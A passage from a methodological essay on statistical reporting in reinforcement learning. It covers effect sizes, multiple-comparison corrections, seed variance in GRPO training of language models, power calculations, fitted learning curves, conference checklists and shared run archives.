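With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Patterson and colleagues therefore prefer an interval for the difference to a hypothesis test, because the interval shows the effect size (how large the difference is). A reader can judge whether a gain is worth the trouble from "between 2.8 and 5.2 points", but not from "p < 0.05".

Cohen's d, a common standardised effect size, divides the difference by the standard deviation. In the example, d is about 0.4 using the standard deviation of the scores and 4 using that of the paired differences. A paper that reports d has to state which standard deviation it used.

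Readers also tend to misread p-values. A p-value of 0.05 means that if the algorithms were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 5% of the time. It does not mean the finding has a 5% chance of being wrong. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations in which, under sensible assumptions, the error rate at p = 0.05 may be as high as 26%.

### More than two algorithms

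Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive. With five independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so each of the five gets a 99% interval instead of a 95% one. The intervals become 66% wider with five paired seeds and 35% wider with 30.

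The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of algorithms; eleven algorithms make 55 pairs. Patterson and colleagues suggest comparing everything with one baseline, or making only the comparisons the research question requires. To test a new way of storing past experience, for example, a researcher could add it to DQN and A3C and compare each modified version with its original. This takes two comparisons instead of the six needed to compare all pairs of the four agents.

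*Position* (2024), a later paper led by Jordan, doubts that full rankings are practical. It argues that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds for each algorithm and environment, with no shortcuts. It instead recommends experiments that explain an algorithm's behaviour.

### Aggregates or individual games

Castro co-wrote the IQM paper and still refers readers to it for guidance on reporting in a 2025 article, but the article argues for focusing less on aggregate scores, however carefully authors compute them. It compares DQN and Rainbow using the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals, and the ranking changes with the choice of games. Castro adds that the best hyperparameters and the training length needed both vary from game to game, so an aggregate mixes the effect of the algorithm with that of the settings. Authors should instead ask which games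 improved, whether those games have something in common, and whether the pattern matches earlier work.

The main reply is that five runs per game leave the results for single games very uncertain. If two algorithms were equally good on all 26 games, testing each game at the 5% level would find 1.3 significant differences on average. A Bonferroni correction for 26 games would make intervals from five paired seeds about 2.6 times as wide. Patterson and colleagues give an example with five algorithms on six environments. With ten runs per environment, the intervals overlapped too much to rank the algorithms on any one environment, but combining all 60 runs gave a clearer order.

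Other questions are about aggregate performance. Jordan and colleagues want to know which algorithms work on a wide variety of tasks with little tuning, and results from a single game cannot show this. Castro would probably reply that a ranking across the Atari games cannot show it either, because those games are not a random sample of the tasks people care about. Patterson and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks in general.

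Aggregate and per-game results can support each other if the author uses the aggregate, with its interval, to test one claim stated in advance and the individual games to suggest explanations to check with more runs. *SUN* reports both. One version of its method ranks first on all four aggregates, but a baseline has the best score in 4 of the 26 combinations of environment and measure. Two of those baseline scores are within one standard error of the best version of SUN. One of the other two is on Pendulum, where a baseline named Random explored more evenly than every version of the method.

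## Reporting when each training run is expensive

Many of the methods described so far need tens or hundreds of training runs. That many runs is realistic for Mountain Car, takes a lot of compute for Atari, and is usually infeasible for large language models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Its main comparisons took 16,000 GPU-hours per run, and its longest run took 100,000. Few groups can repeat runs of that size, so researchers have to learn more from each run and be careful about what they conclude.

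### Training against an answer checker

Reinforcement learning starts with a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. It trains the model further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result. The model writes an answer, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 if not. Each answer is an episode, and its return is that single reward.

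A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. GRPO calculates a weight for each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

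Researchers usually report accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A typical table has one row per method and one column per benchmark, and all the numbers in a row may come from a single run. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, says that results usually come from one or three seeds and argues that most small gains would not hold up if researchers properly accounted for variation between runs.

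### Runs that agree and runs that do not

Several groups measured that variation for plain GRPO, with very different results. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model three times, and its average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 50.22%, 50.16% and 49.50%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *QLPO*, also used three seeds, with two smaller models and five benchmarks. Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, used four seeds on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Two runs scored 43.2% and 47.0%, and the other two both scored 7.7%.

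| Study | Model size | Runs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | 8 billion | 3 | 50.0% | 0.4 points |
| Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | 3 | 68.7% | 0.5 points |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 billion | 3 | 43.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pant and colleagues | 3 billion | 4 | 26.4% | 21.6 points |

No Countdown run scored close to the mean of 26.4%. A researcher who trained only once would have reported either about 45% or about 8%, depending on the seed.

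The last two rows have models of about the same size, so model size does not explain the gap. The success rate at the start of training may explain it better. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with two seeds. When the prompt included three solved examples, the untrained model answered 18.3% of the questions correctly, and the two runs ended at 52.0% and 53.6%. When the prompt contained only the question, the untrained model answered 0.23% correctly, and two shorter runs ended at 8.9% and 1.3%. Without the examples, a training step of 256 answers initially contained an average of only 0.6 correct ones, so what the model learned depended on which few answers happened to be right.

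Countdown may have had the same problem. In the runs where Pant and colleagues tracked progress by difficulty, the model's success rate was still close to zero on all but the easiest problems after 100 steps. They also used groups of only four answers. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all four answers are wrong in 81% of groups, compared with 66% for groups of eight. Varying the starting success rate on one task, with many seeds, would settle this, but nobody has run that experiment.

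Runs in the other studies also agree partly because training changed the models so little. Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points from GRPO, rising from an average of 37.3% to 43.0%. A standard deviation of 0.7 points is small next to 43% but is about an eighth of the gain. Averaging over benchmarks further reduces the variation between runs. Shan and colleagues' three runs differed by 0.7 points on the benchmark average and by 2.3 points on the AIME 2024 competition problems alone. In Chen and colleagues' runs, response length varied much more than accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 12% of the mean for both models, so a paper about shorter answers needs its own estimate of how much length varies between runs.

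Three similar runs also cannot rule out collapses, since even ten DQN runs could miss every failure on PuddleWorld.

Pant and colleagues mainly study a method that adjusts the difficulty of the training problems as the model improves. It averaged 42.4% accuracy, against 35.0% for a fixed easy-to-hard schedule, and beat the schedule on all four seeds, by 1.3, 17.0, 5.9 and 5.6 points. The 95% t-interval for the average difference is about −3 to 18 points, so the researchers claim that the ordering is consistent but not that the difference is statistically significant. They are equally cautious about a one-seed experiment in which accuracy fell from 58.9% to 26.2% when they switched off part of the method. That seed was the method's best, and plain GRPO's accuracy varied between seeds by even more than that drop.

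### Test questions and training runs

The same model would get a different benchmark score on a different set of questions. For an accuracy near 50% on m independent questions, the 95% interval is the score ± 1.96 × √(0.25/m). Verma gives this margin as 16.3 percentage points for 36 questions, 9.8 for 100, 4.4 for 500 and 3.1 for 1,000. In one of the book's projects, a checkpoint scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500.

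A larger test set narrows this interval but doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Going from 500 to 5,000 questions cuts the uncertainty due to the questions from 4.4 points to 1.4, but if runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single run can still land 9.8 points above or below the method's average. Pant and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 problems, so the choice of problems cannot account for a 39-point gap between runs.

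Agreement between seeds is not evidence about how a method would score on other problems. Shan and colleagues tested every run on the same 30 AIME problems, sampling 16 answers to each. The three GRPO runs got 127, 116 and 118 of the 480 answers right. The repeated sampling makes each run's score less noisy, but a different set of 30 problems could have raised or lowered all three scores together.

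Like pairing runs by seed, testing two models on the same questions removes variation that they share. Hou argues that this makes a one-point difference meaningful on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, but such a difference is statistically significant only if exactly one of the models is right on less than about 3.4% of the questions. If that share is d, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/1,319). When d is 20%, the 95% interval extends 2.4 points either way. Even a significant difference applies only to the two trained models compared, and retraining either one could reverse it.

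Scores also depend on how the model chooses its words. Before any training, Hou's model scored 42.3% when it always chose the most likely next word and 21.4% when it sampled words in proportion to their probabilities. A paper that used sampling for its baseline and the most likely word for its trained model could therefore report a gain of about 21 points even if training had no effect. Captions need to state the number of training runs, the number of questions, the number of answers per question and how the model chose its words.

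### How many runs a claim needs

The power calculation from the section on repeated runs can be solved for the number of runs per method:

n ≈ 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / Δ²

σ is the standard deviation between training runs, and Δ is the true gain the researcher wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, z_β is 0.84. With σ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.05 (5 percentage points each), n is 2 × 7.85 × 1 = 15.7, which rounds up to 16. Verma gives the figures in the second column below. The third column halves σ, and the last converts Verma's figures to total GPU-hours for two methods, at 16,000 GPU-hours per run.

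| True gain | Runs per method, σ = 5 points | Runs per method, σ = 2.5 points | GPU-hours, σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 4 | 512,000 |
| 3 points | 44 | 11 | 1.4 million |
| 2 points | 99 | 25 | 3.2 million |

Even the cheapest comparison in the last column would cost more than Khatri and colleagues' entire study. According to a caption in Verma's book, a 5-point gain is defensible with three runs, but the table it describes and the formula both give 16. With three runs per method, the chance of detecting such a gain is below one in four.

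The formula depends on a good estimate of σ, which has to come from independent training runs. Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty due to a small test set. The σ values measured in 2026 lead to very different run counts. For Chen and colleagues' larger model, σ was 0.5 points, so detecting a one-point gain would take four runs per method, or slightly more once the calculation allows for so few runs. On Countdown, σ was 21.6 points, so detecting a 5-point gain would take 293 runs per method, and the formula's assumption of a bell curve would be badly wrong anyway.

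A standard deviation estimated from three runs is even less reliable than one from Colas and colleagues' five-run pilots. Even if results are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. If the estimate is 0.5 points, detecting a one-point gain could therefore require from 2 to about 155 runs.

Researchers can also look for a setup whose results vary less between runs, because the number of runs needed is proportional to σ². In one of Verma's experiments, storing the model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the number of runs needed from 56 to 6 or 7. The result would apply to the compressed model, and someone would have to check whether it holds for the uncompressed one.

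A common compromise is to repeat only some of the runs. Shan and colleagues repeated two of their three baselines but ran their own method once. It averaged 51.90%, which they describe as clearly distinguished from both of those baselines. The stronger one averaged 50.85% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points. That gives a 95% prediction interval of 48.7% to 53.0% for a fourth run, so the new method's score could be within the baseline's normal variation. Two more runs of the new method would have been more informative than the repeats of the weaker baseline.

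### A formula for the learning curve

Evaluations within a run all share that run's luck, so a learning curve cannot replace repeated runs, but it does provide many points to which researchers can fit a formula. Khatri and colleagues fit one that relates the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct, to the compute C spent so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The formula has four parameters:

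- **R₀** is the pass rate at the start of reinforcement learning.
- **A** is the ceiling, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- **C_mid** is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, since the denominator is then 2.
- **B** is the steepness. With B = 1, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute. With B = 2, it takes 9 times as much.

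The curve is S-shaped (a sigmoid) when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Khatri and colleagues found it more stable than the power laws researchers use for pretraining.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and held out 1,000 problems to measure the learning curve. After every 100 training steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fit because the earliest data made it unstable.

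To test the predictions, they fitted the formula to the first half of each 16,000-GPU-hour run and compared the extrapolated curve with the second half. With their final recipe, they fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours and trained on to 100,000. For a larger model of a different design, they fitted up to 16,000 and trained on to 45,000. In each case, the later points lay close to the prediction. The test favours stable training, because they report close agreement for stable recipes, and some of their early variants became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours. The formula can only rise or level off, so it cannot predict a collapse.

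Khatri and colleagues ran their final recipe three times independently and got a margin of ±0.02 for the ceiling, which they use to judge which differences between recipes are real. One change, a more precise number format in the model's last layer, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well outside the margin. This method avoids repeating every recipe, but it assumes that the others vary as little as the one they repeated. The Countdown runs show how wrong that assumption could be. The effect of a change also depended on the rest of the recipe. Removing the more precise format from the finished recipe made little difference for the same model.

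### Curves that cross

Fitted curves are most useful when the method that leads early falls behind later. Suppose two methods start at a pass rate of 0.2, and both curves have a steepness of 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.6 and reaches its midpoint after 1 unit of compute, while the second has a ceiling of 0.8 and reaches its midpoint after 6 units.

| Compute | 1 | 3 | 9 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
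| First method | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Second method | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The curves cross at C = 9, where 0.4 × C/(C + 1) equals 0.6 × C/(C + 6). A researcher who stopped at 3 units would report a 10-point lead for the first method and could not tell from the final scores alone that the lead was about to disappear.

Khatri and colleagues found several such cases. Small batches of problems looked better early in training, but larger batches overtook them. Allowing the model to write 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate.

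However, the early part of a curve may not determine the ceiling. In the example, a third curve with a ceiling of 0.6, a midpoint of 3 and a steepness of 1.18 stays within 0.003 of the second method's curve from 1 to 3 units of compute, which is about the size of the random error in one evaluation with 16,000 answers. But at 100 units, the third curve is at 0.59 and the second is at 0.77.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to solve chess puzzles. Their runs covered only the rising part of the curve, so they could not estimate the ceiling reliably. They instead used a log-linear formula, which approximates the sigmoid near one point and has no ceiling to estimate. In this formula, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

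### Two formulas, one set of points

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two formulas on a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained it on mathematics problems in one run and on a mixture of mathematics and coding in another, and fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps. Both explained more than 99% of the variation on average, and the fitted curves were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

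The log-linear formula predicted the mathematics run more closely than the sigmoid did. The mixed run levelled off, so the sigmoid was closer on average and on several benchmarks, while the log-linear formula increasingly overestimated the scores. Each result comes from a single run, so a different seed might have changed which formula was closer.

Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of how training shifts a language model between reasoning strategies, that both formulas approximate the same process over a limited range. This helps explain why a good fit does not identify the right formula. The second method in the example above reaches its midpoint, a score of 0.50, after 6 units. A log-linear curve with the same slope at that point predicts 0.604 at 12 units, and the sigmoid predicts 0.600. At 60 units, the log-linear curve predicts 0.85, which is above the ceiling,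 and the sigmoid predicts 0.75. Doubling the compute is therefore a weak test of which formula is right, even when it is a good test of the forecast.

The kind of test matters too. Khatri and colleagues measured their curves on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks and found that predictions held up for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. Scores on individual benchmarks also fluctuated more than the average across benchmarks.

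An author who publishes a fitted curve should plot the measured points and mark where the fitted range ends. Fitting both formulas requires no extra training, and a claim that one method will overtake another is much safer if both formulas predict it. Running both methods long enough to confirm the crossing is still the best evidence, and it needs compute for two runs instead of dozens.

### The peak and the last checkpoint

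With only two runs, reporting the highest point of each curve instead of the last can change which run ranks first. Hou's published curves include two examples of this. The first two rows below are two seeds of the same 200-step configuration. The other two are 80-step runs, one with a high learning rate (step size) and one with a low one.

| Run | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
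| Standard setting, seed 0 | 55.3% (step 150) | 52.0% |
| Standard setting, seed 1 | 53.6% (last step) | 53.6% |
| High learning rate | 47.8% (step 30) | 37.2% |
| Low learning rate | 45.4% (last step) | 45.4% |

Seed 0 beats seed 1 on peak accuracy, and the high learning rate beats the low one, but both rankings reverse on final accuracy. The seed reversal could easily be luck, because the two runs differ only in their seeds and picking the peak adds some luck too. The learning-rate reversal is too large for test noise to explain. The high learning rate was damaging a model that had been improving, yet it would look like the better setting in a table of best checkpoints.

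The curves also show that accuracy at the low learning rate was still rising at step 80, so neither column gives its eventual score. The standard learning rate reached 52.6% in the same 80 steps. A researcher with money for one more run would learn more by extending the low-rate run than by repeating the high-rate one, and could know that only from the curves.

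## What conferences ask for, what authors share and what it costs

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences, whose written rules set a minimum for what a paper must report. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to answer yes, no or not applicable to each of 16 checklist questions and to justify each answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers that lack the checklist before reviewing them, and publishes the answers with each accepted paper. Four of the questions directly concern curves and parameter settings.

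| Topic | What authors have to address | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Everything needed to reproduce the main results | Whether to offer code, instructions or access to a model |
| Experimental details | Hyperparameters and how the authors chose them | How many settings to try, and whether baselines get equal tuning |
| Statistical significance | Error bars or similar information for the main claims | The number of runs and the kind of error bar |
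| Compute | Hardware, compute per run, an estimated total, and whether the project used more than the paper reports | How much detail to give about failed and preliminary runs |

None of the 16 questions mentions learning curves or sensitivity plots. An author could truthfully answer yes to all four of these questions by reporting a table of final scores, three runs per method, one tuned setting and a labelled standard error.

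The guidance on error bars is more demanding than the question. Authors should state which source of variation the bars cover, how they computed the bars, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. Student's interval for algorithm B's five runs, 84 to 106, breaks this rule because the maximum score is 100. A bar of one standard error, from 91 to 99, follows the rule but doesn't show that one run scored 79.

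Authors may also answer no when asked about error bars. NeurIPS accepts, for example, that computing them would take too much computation, as did NeurIPS (2022). A group with enough compute for only one 16,000-GPU-hour run per method can therefore comply without repeating any runs. For reproducibility, however, the guidance warns that a no "will not be perceived well" by reviewers.

In its 2023 error-bar question, NeurIPS asked for error bars, for example over random seeds, or other information about significance. It added the guidance on sources of variation in 2024. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticises this expansion as "statistics creep" but accepts that checking whether a result is stable is reasonable. Recht's example of wildly variable results is reinforcement learning on a simulated robot.

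### Page limits and other venues

NeurIPS (2026) limits the main text to nine pages and does not require reviewers to read supplementary material. Its template warns authors not to put experiments critical to the main claims in an appendix. Since 26 learning curves will rarely fit in nine pages, authors have to decide which ones the main claim depends on, and reviewers may never look at the rest.

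The International Conference on Machine Learning similarly limits the main body to eight pages but allows any number of pages of references and appendices in the same file (ICML, 2026). Authors can therefore include as many curves as they like in the appendices, but not every reviewer reads those.

The International Conference on Learning Representations invites authors to add a reproducibility statement, which can point to code, proofs or a description of the data processing. The statement does not count toward the page limit, and because it is optional, it does not require authors to show learning curves.

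Reinforcement learning also has its own conference, RLC, and its own journal, RLJ, which takes submissions once a year. The journal's 2026 editors chair the conference's programme, so they could set one rule on learning curves for both. Their reviewers are probably the most familiar with the problem.

NAACL, a language-processing conference, has asked for more detail about tuning than NeurIPS does. Its *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) includes the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the bounds of each hyperparameter, the search method and the criterion for choosing the final values. If a reinforcement-learning paper reported all of this and the spread between runs, readers could estimate the maximisation bias in its tuned scores.

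### What papers contain

For *Position*, Scott Jordan and four colleagues searched the NeurIPS 2022 proceedings for papers with reinforcement learning in the title or keywords. They found 188, excluded the mainly theoretical ones, and sorted the experiments in the other 144 into categories. A paper could fall into more than one.

| Kind of experiment | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking: comparing at least two methods on one or more environments | 131 | 91% |
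| Ablation: varying hyperparameters or components | 73 | 51% |
| Scientific testing: examining how an algorithm works | 51 | 35% |
| Qualitative illustrations or examples | 49 | 34% |

These figures don't show how many papers plotted sensitivity to a hyperparameter. The ablation category also includes experiments that change a component, and Jordan's team elsewhere gives a sensitivity test as an example of scientific testing.

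The survey did not count runs either, but the same paper notes that highly cited work from 2015 to 2018, including the papers that introduced PPO and SAC, often used one, three or five seeds, much like the early papers on the Atari 100K benchmark. These examples do not measure a trend across comparable samples.

The survey also cannot show whether the checklist changed what researchers do, because it covers a single year and did not count error bars. Jordan's team says few researchers have adopted the more rigorous methods, which suggests any effect was small. NeurIPS publishes the checklist answers, so someone could count the reinforcement-learning papers marked yes on the error-bar question each year and check a sample of them against their plots.

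*Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) examined the learning curves in a selection of influential papers and found no uniformity on any aspect. Some papers plotted the return during training and others the return in test episodes. Two papers shaded one standard deviation around the mean, one shaded half a standard deviation, one the range from the lowest run to the highest, and one a 95% bootstrap interval. For five runs with a standard deviation of 20, these bands would extend about 20, 10, 23 and 16 points to either side of the mean. Other papers did not define the band or did not draw one. Most of the papers that smoothed their curves gave too little detail to reproduce the smoothing. The longer NeurIPS guidance covers undefined bands but not unexplained smoothing.

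### A public archive of runs

Open RL Benchmark is also the name of the archive that Huang and colleagues built to share complete records. At publication, it held nearly 25,000 runs totaling 72,000 hours, or more than eight years. The runs come from a dozen software libraries and the original code of several algorithms. They cover Atari, simulated robots and small control tasks, among others.

Each record links its measurements to the number of environment steps and to the clock time. The measurements include:

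- the returns, episode lengths and number of steps collected per second;
- internal quantities of the algorithm, such as PPO's losses and the randomness of its actions;
- settings that change during training, such as a falling learning rate;
- the load on the computer, including memory use, power and temperature.

The record also contains every hyperparameter, the exact versions of the supporting software, and the command that started the run, including its seed. For runs from CleanRL, a library that keeps each algorithm in one file, a short program turns the identifier of a run into instructions for repeating it:

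1. Create a fresh software environment.
2. Install the recorded versions of all supporting packages.
3. Download the program file that produced the run.
4. Start it with the recorded command, for example PPO on Breakout with seed 3.

Huang and colleagues point out that papers often leave out sudden collapses in learning or average them away. With the seed and the software versions, a researcher can try to reproduce a collapse in a single run and look for its cause.

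Few other projects shared this much. Huang and colleagues reviewed widely used libraries and found that several, including Acme and TorchRL, published summaries or plots without the raw data. Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching library, provided benchmark curves but not the data behind them. Google's Dopamine was among the best, providing the trained agents and raw evaluation data for individual seeds.

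### What a reader can do with raw curves

Readers can see from raw curves whether some runs failed, even when the published mean looks good. They can also compute a different summary number, such as the average over training or the interquartile mean, or pair runs by seed. Agarwal and colleagues could recheck published rankings on Atari and simulated control tasks largely because they had the original researchers' runs.

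Some claims, such as those about training speed, cannot be checked from a plot of return against steps. Cleanba's developers wanted to show that their system, which trains on many processors at once, was faster than earlier versions of the algorithm IMPALA. For those versions they found only smoothed curves, on a set of Atari games that did not match the usual 57, so they had to rerun the older systems. They recorded clock times along with returns and added all the runs to Open RL Benchmark, so other groups won't have to repeat the work.

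Reusing a baseline saves about half the computing in a comparison of two methods. Huang and colleagues demonstrate this with PPO, which trains a network to predict returns. The usual prediction target mixes observed rewards with the network's own estimates, and they replaced it with the full observed return. They took the baseline from existing runs and ran only the new version, three times on each of 15 environments, or 45 runs in all. The change made PPO worse on seven Atari games and about equally good on the other eight tasks. Three runs per environment give only a rough result, but anyone can add runs with new seeds for either version.

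Publishing returns takes little storage. Suppose a paper compares four algorithms on ten robot tasks, with 30 runs each of a million steps in episodes of 1,000. Storing a step count and a return takes 16 bytes per episode, or about 19 megabytes for all 1,200 runs. NeurIPS accepts supplementary files of up to 100 megabytes. Five runs each of two algorithms on 60 Atari games at 200 million frames would take about 480 megabytes if a typical episode has 1,000 actions. Averaging over every 100,000 frames would cut that to about 19 megabytes but lose the individual episodes, so the full log is better kept in a public repository.

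### When reusing a baseline is unsafe

A baseline from someone else's archive is comparable only if the task was the same. On Atari, Castro finds that the number of frames the agent sees at once, the number of frames each action lasts and the set of available actions can all have a large effect on DQN's performance. By default, losing a life ends the training episode in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, but not in Dopamine or Gymnasium. A researcher who builds a new agent on Dopamine and takes the DQN curve from CleanRL would therefore be comparing two versions of the game as well as two agents.

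Huang and colleagues warn that the libraries in their archive use different evaluation methods and different names for similar quantities, and that the archive has no version control for runs. A study should therefore list the identifier of every run it reuses.

Reusing a library's curves can also repeat the untuned-baseline problem, though with less compute, if the library's default settings came from a different task. Having several archives to choose from creates a new opportunity for selective reporting. If five libraries provide PPO curves, a researcher can pick the weakest after seeing the results and report a larger improvement over what looks to readers like a legitimate public baseline.

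Running the baseline a few times on one's own system is a weak check that the setup is the same as the archived one. Suppose the archive has ten runs with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The mean of three new runs from an identical setup would fall between about 70 and 130 in 95% of cases, so only a large mismatch would stand out. Repeating one archived run with its own seed is a stronger test if the simulator and hardware give repeatable results, because the two curves should then match. If they don't, the researcher should find out why or train a new baseline.

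Reproduction by outsiders is also becoming more organised. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which invites researchers to repeat published work, began at ICLR in 2018. NeurIPS made it an official track in its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), the first time a major machine-learning conference had done so, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026). Coding agents have started to do similar work. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) is a guide for agents that try to reproduce papers from that conference, and it includes instructions to keep a logbook with a page for each major claim. Agents can make small experiments less work to check, but they still need the compute to repeat the original training runs.

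### Can anyone afford rigorous benchmarks?

The strongest objection to fuller records is that the runs take far more computation than storing or plotting the results. *Position* estimates how many runs a reliable ranking needs. Jordan's team ran each of eight algorithms on each of 14 small tasks about 334,000 times, which gave nearly exact averages. They then simulated 1,000 smaller studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm-task pair, and computed bootstrap intervals for each algorithm's aggregate score.

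With 100 seeds and equal weights on all tasks, the intervals were on average 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Two algorithms that scored 0.6 and 0.7 would therefore have overlapping intervals. Weights chosen to prevent any algorithm from winning through a favourable mix of tasks widened the intervals to about 0.18. With equal weights, the intervals also missed the true value too often until there were about 100 seeds according to the text, or 50 according to a caption. The paper's figure of hundreds to thousands of seeds for finding the best algorithm is based on these results.

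Jordan's team concludes that rigorous benchmarking is practical only with thousands of processor cores and runs that last a few minutes. Running eight algorithms on 14 tasks with 1,000 seeds each takes 112,000 runs. At five minutes per run, a cluster of 1,000 cores could finish them in under ten hours. At 2.9 hours per run, the average in Open RL Benchmark, they would take a total of about 323,000 hours, more than four times the combined running time of all the runs in that archive.

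Several choices in the study raise this number. To be right about every algorithm at once, the researchers divided the permitted error rate by 112, the number of combinations. Assuming a normal distribution, this makes each interval about 1.8 times as wide, which takes 3.2 times as many seeds to offset. They also counted two algorithms as tied whenever their intervals overlapped, which takes roughly twice as many seeds as testing the difference directly. Three of the eight algorithms drew a random step size for each run, so their results varied with the step size as well as the seed.

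An author who plans one comparison between two fully specified algorithms avoids all three, so the 1,000-seed figure does not apply to every paper. The gap between the algorithms matters most. Jordan's team needed many more seeds to separate three similar algorithms than three that performed very differently. Patterson and colleagues' cross-environment benchmark, for example, ranked its four algorithms correctly every time. The calculation is therefore good evidence against ranking many similar algorithms with five seeds, but weaker evidence against using benchmarks to detect large differences.

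### Small experiments that test an explanation

Jordan's team proposes that researchers spend more of their effort on scientific testing, and illustrates this with two ways of making an agent explore. One gives the agent a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, equal to β/√n for an action it has taken n times in the same state. The other starts some episodes in states the agent has rarely visited.

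The test environment is a maze of four rooms with a reward of 5 for reaching a goal ten steps from the start and 10 for one 17 steps away. One move in three goes in a random other direction. The researchers ran each version 100 times and tested three hypotheses:

- **A larger β makes the agent's behaviour more varied.** It did, although the effect faded during training. With β = 5, the first bonus for an action is as large as the nearer goal's reward, and the agent practically ignored the goals until the bonuses had shrunk. With a very small β, it tended to settle for the nearer goal.
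- **Changing the starting place makes the agent spend more time in the far room.** It did, at both values of β and all the levels of random movement they tried.
- **Exploration improves the agent's behaviour everywhere, not just along its usual route.** Both methods helped, and changing the starting place helped most. But no version came close to the best possible estimates for the whole maze, which the researchers suspect was partly because the step size never decreased.

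A benchmark score at one value of β would have shown which method won there, but not why or what might reverse the result. The experiment also suggests developing a rule for setting β that accounts for the size of the rewards.

Scientific testing can also suit runs that need too much compute to repeat. A researcher can pause a single run, switch the exploration method, train briefly, measure the effect, and return to the saved state to try another method. This takes a small fraction of the compute of separate full runs. However, every branch starts from the same agent, so the results could depend on that agent's history. Branching from several checkpoints of one run would only partly solve this.

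### Why large benchmarks are still useful

A result from a four-room maze may not hold in a large environment where the agent needs a neural network. Jordan's team acknowledges that the network might misjudge how familiar a situation is, which would spoil the bonus. They would therefore keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside a controlled experiment, and let authors use fewer runs because this claim is weaker. They also ask authors to show the tasks where the algorithm fails.

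Castro, who also wants more research into how algorithms work, gives another reason to keep established benchmarks. Researchers who design their own environments may unintentionally build in features their method needs. Professional designers made the Atari games for human players, long before anyone trained these agents on them. Reviewers also know the games well enough to notice an odd result.

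Testing on more environments also helps statistically, since Jordan's team found that it reduced the uncertainty in the aggregate score. When the full set takes too much compute, Castro points to subsets of five or ten Atari games chosen to predict performance on all of them, and to MinAtar, a set of simplified games that need far less. Shared archives save more compute, because after one laboratory trains a baseline on 57 games, others can reuse the runs.

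Large benchmarks and small experiments therefore suit different claims. A claim that a method is better across Atari needs results on those games, with enough runs to support it. A small experiment can directly test the claim that a method works because it visits rare situations, and it often needs little enough compute to allow 100 runs.

### What to publish, and where

The paper itself should contain:

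- learning curves for the experiments behind the main claims, with the number of runs and the meaning of the band in the caption;
- one summary number chosen in advance, with an interval for the difference between methods;
- a sensitivity plot for any hyperparameter the new method adds;
- how the authors tuned every method, including the baselines, and how many runs failed.

The appendix should contain:

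- curves for every task, with individual runs where they are readable;
- the range and number of settings tried for each method, the seeds used for tuning and testing, and the chosen values;
- environment options and software versions;
- compute per run and for the whole project, including abandoned experiments.

The data release should contain:

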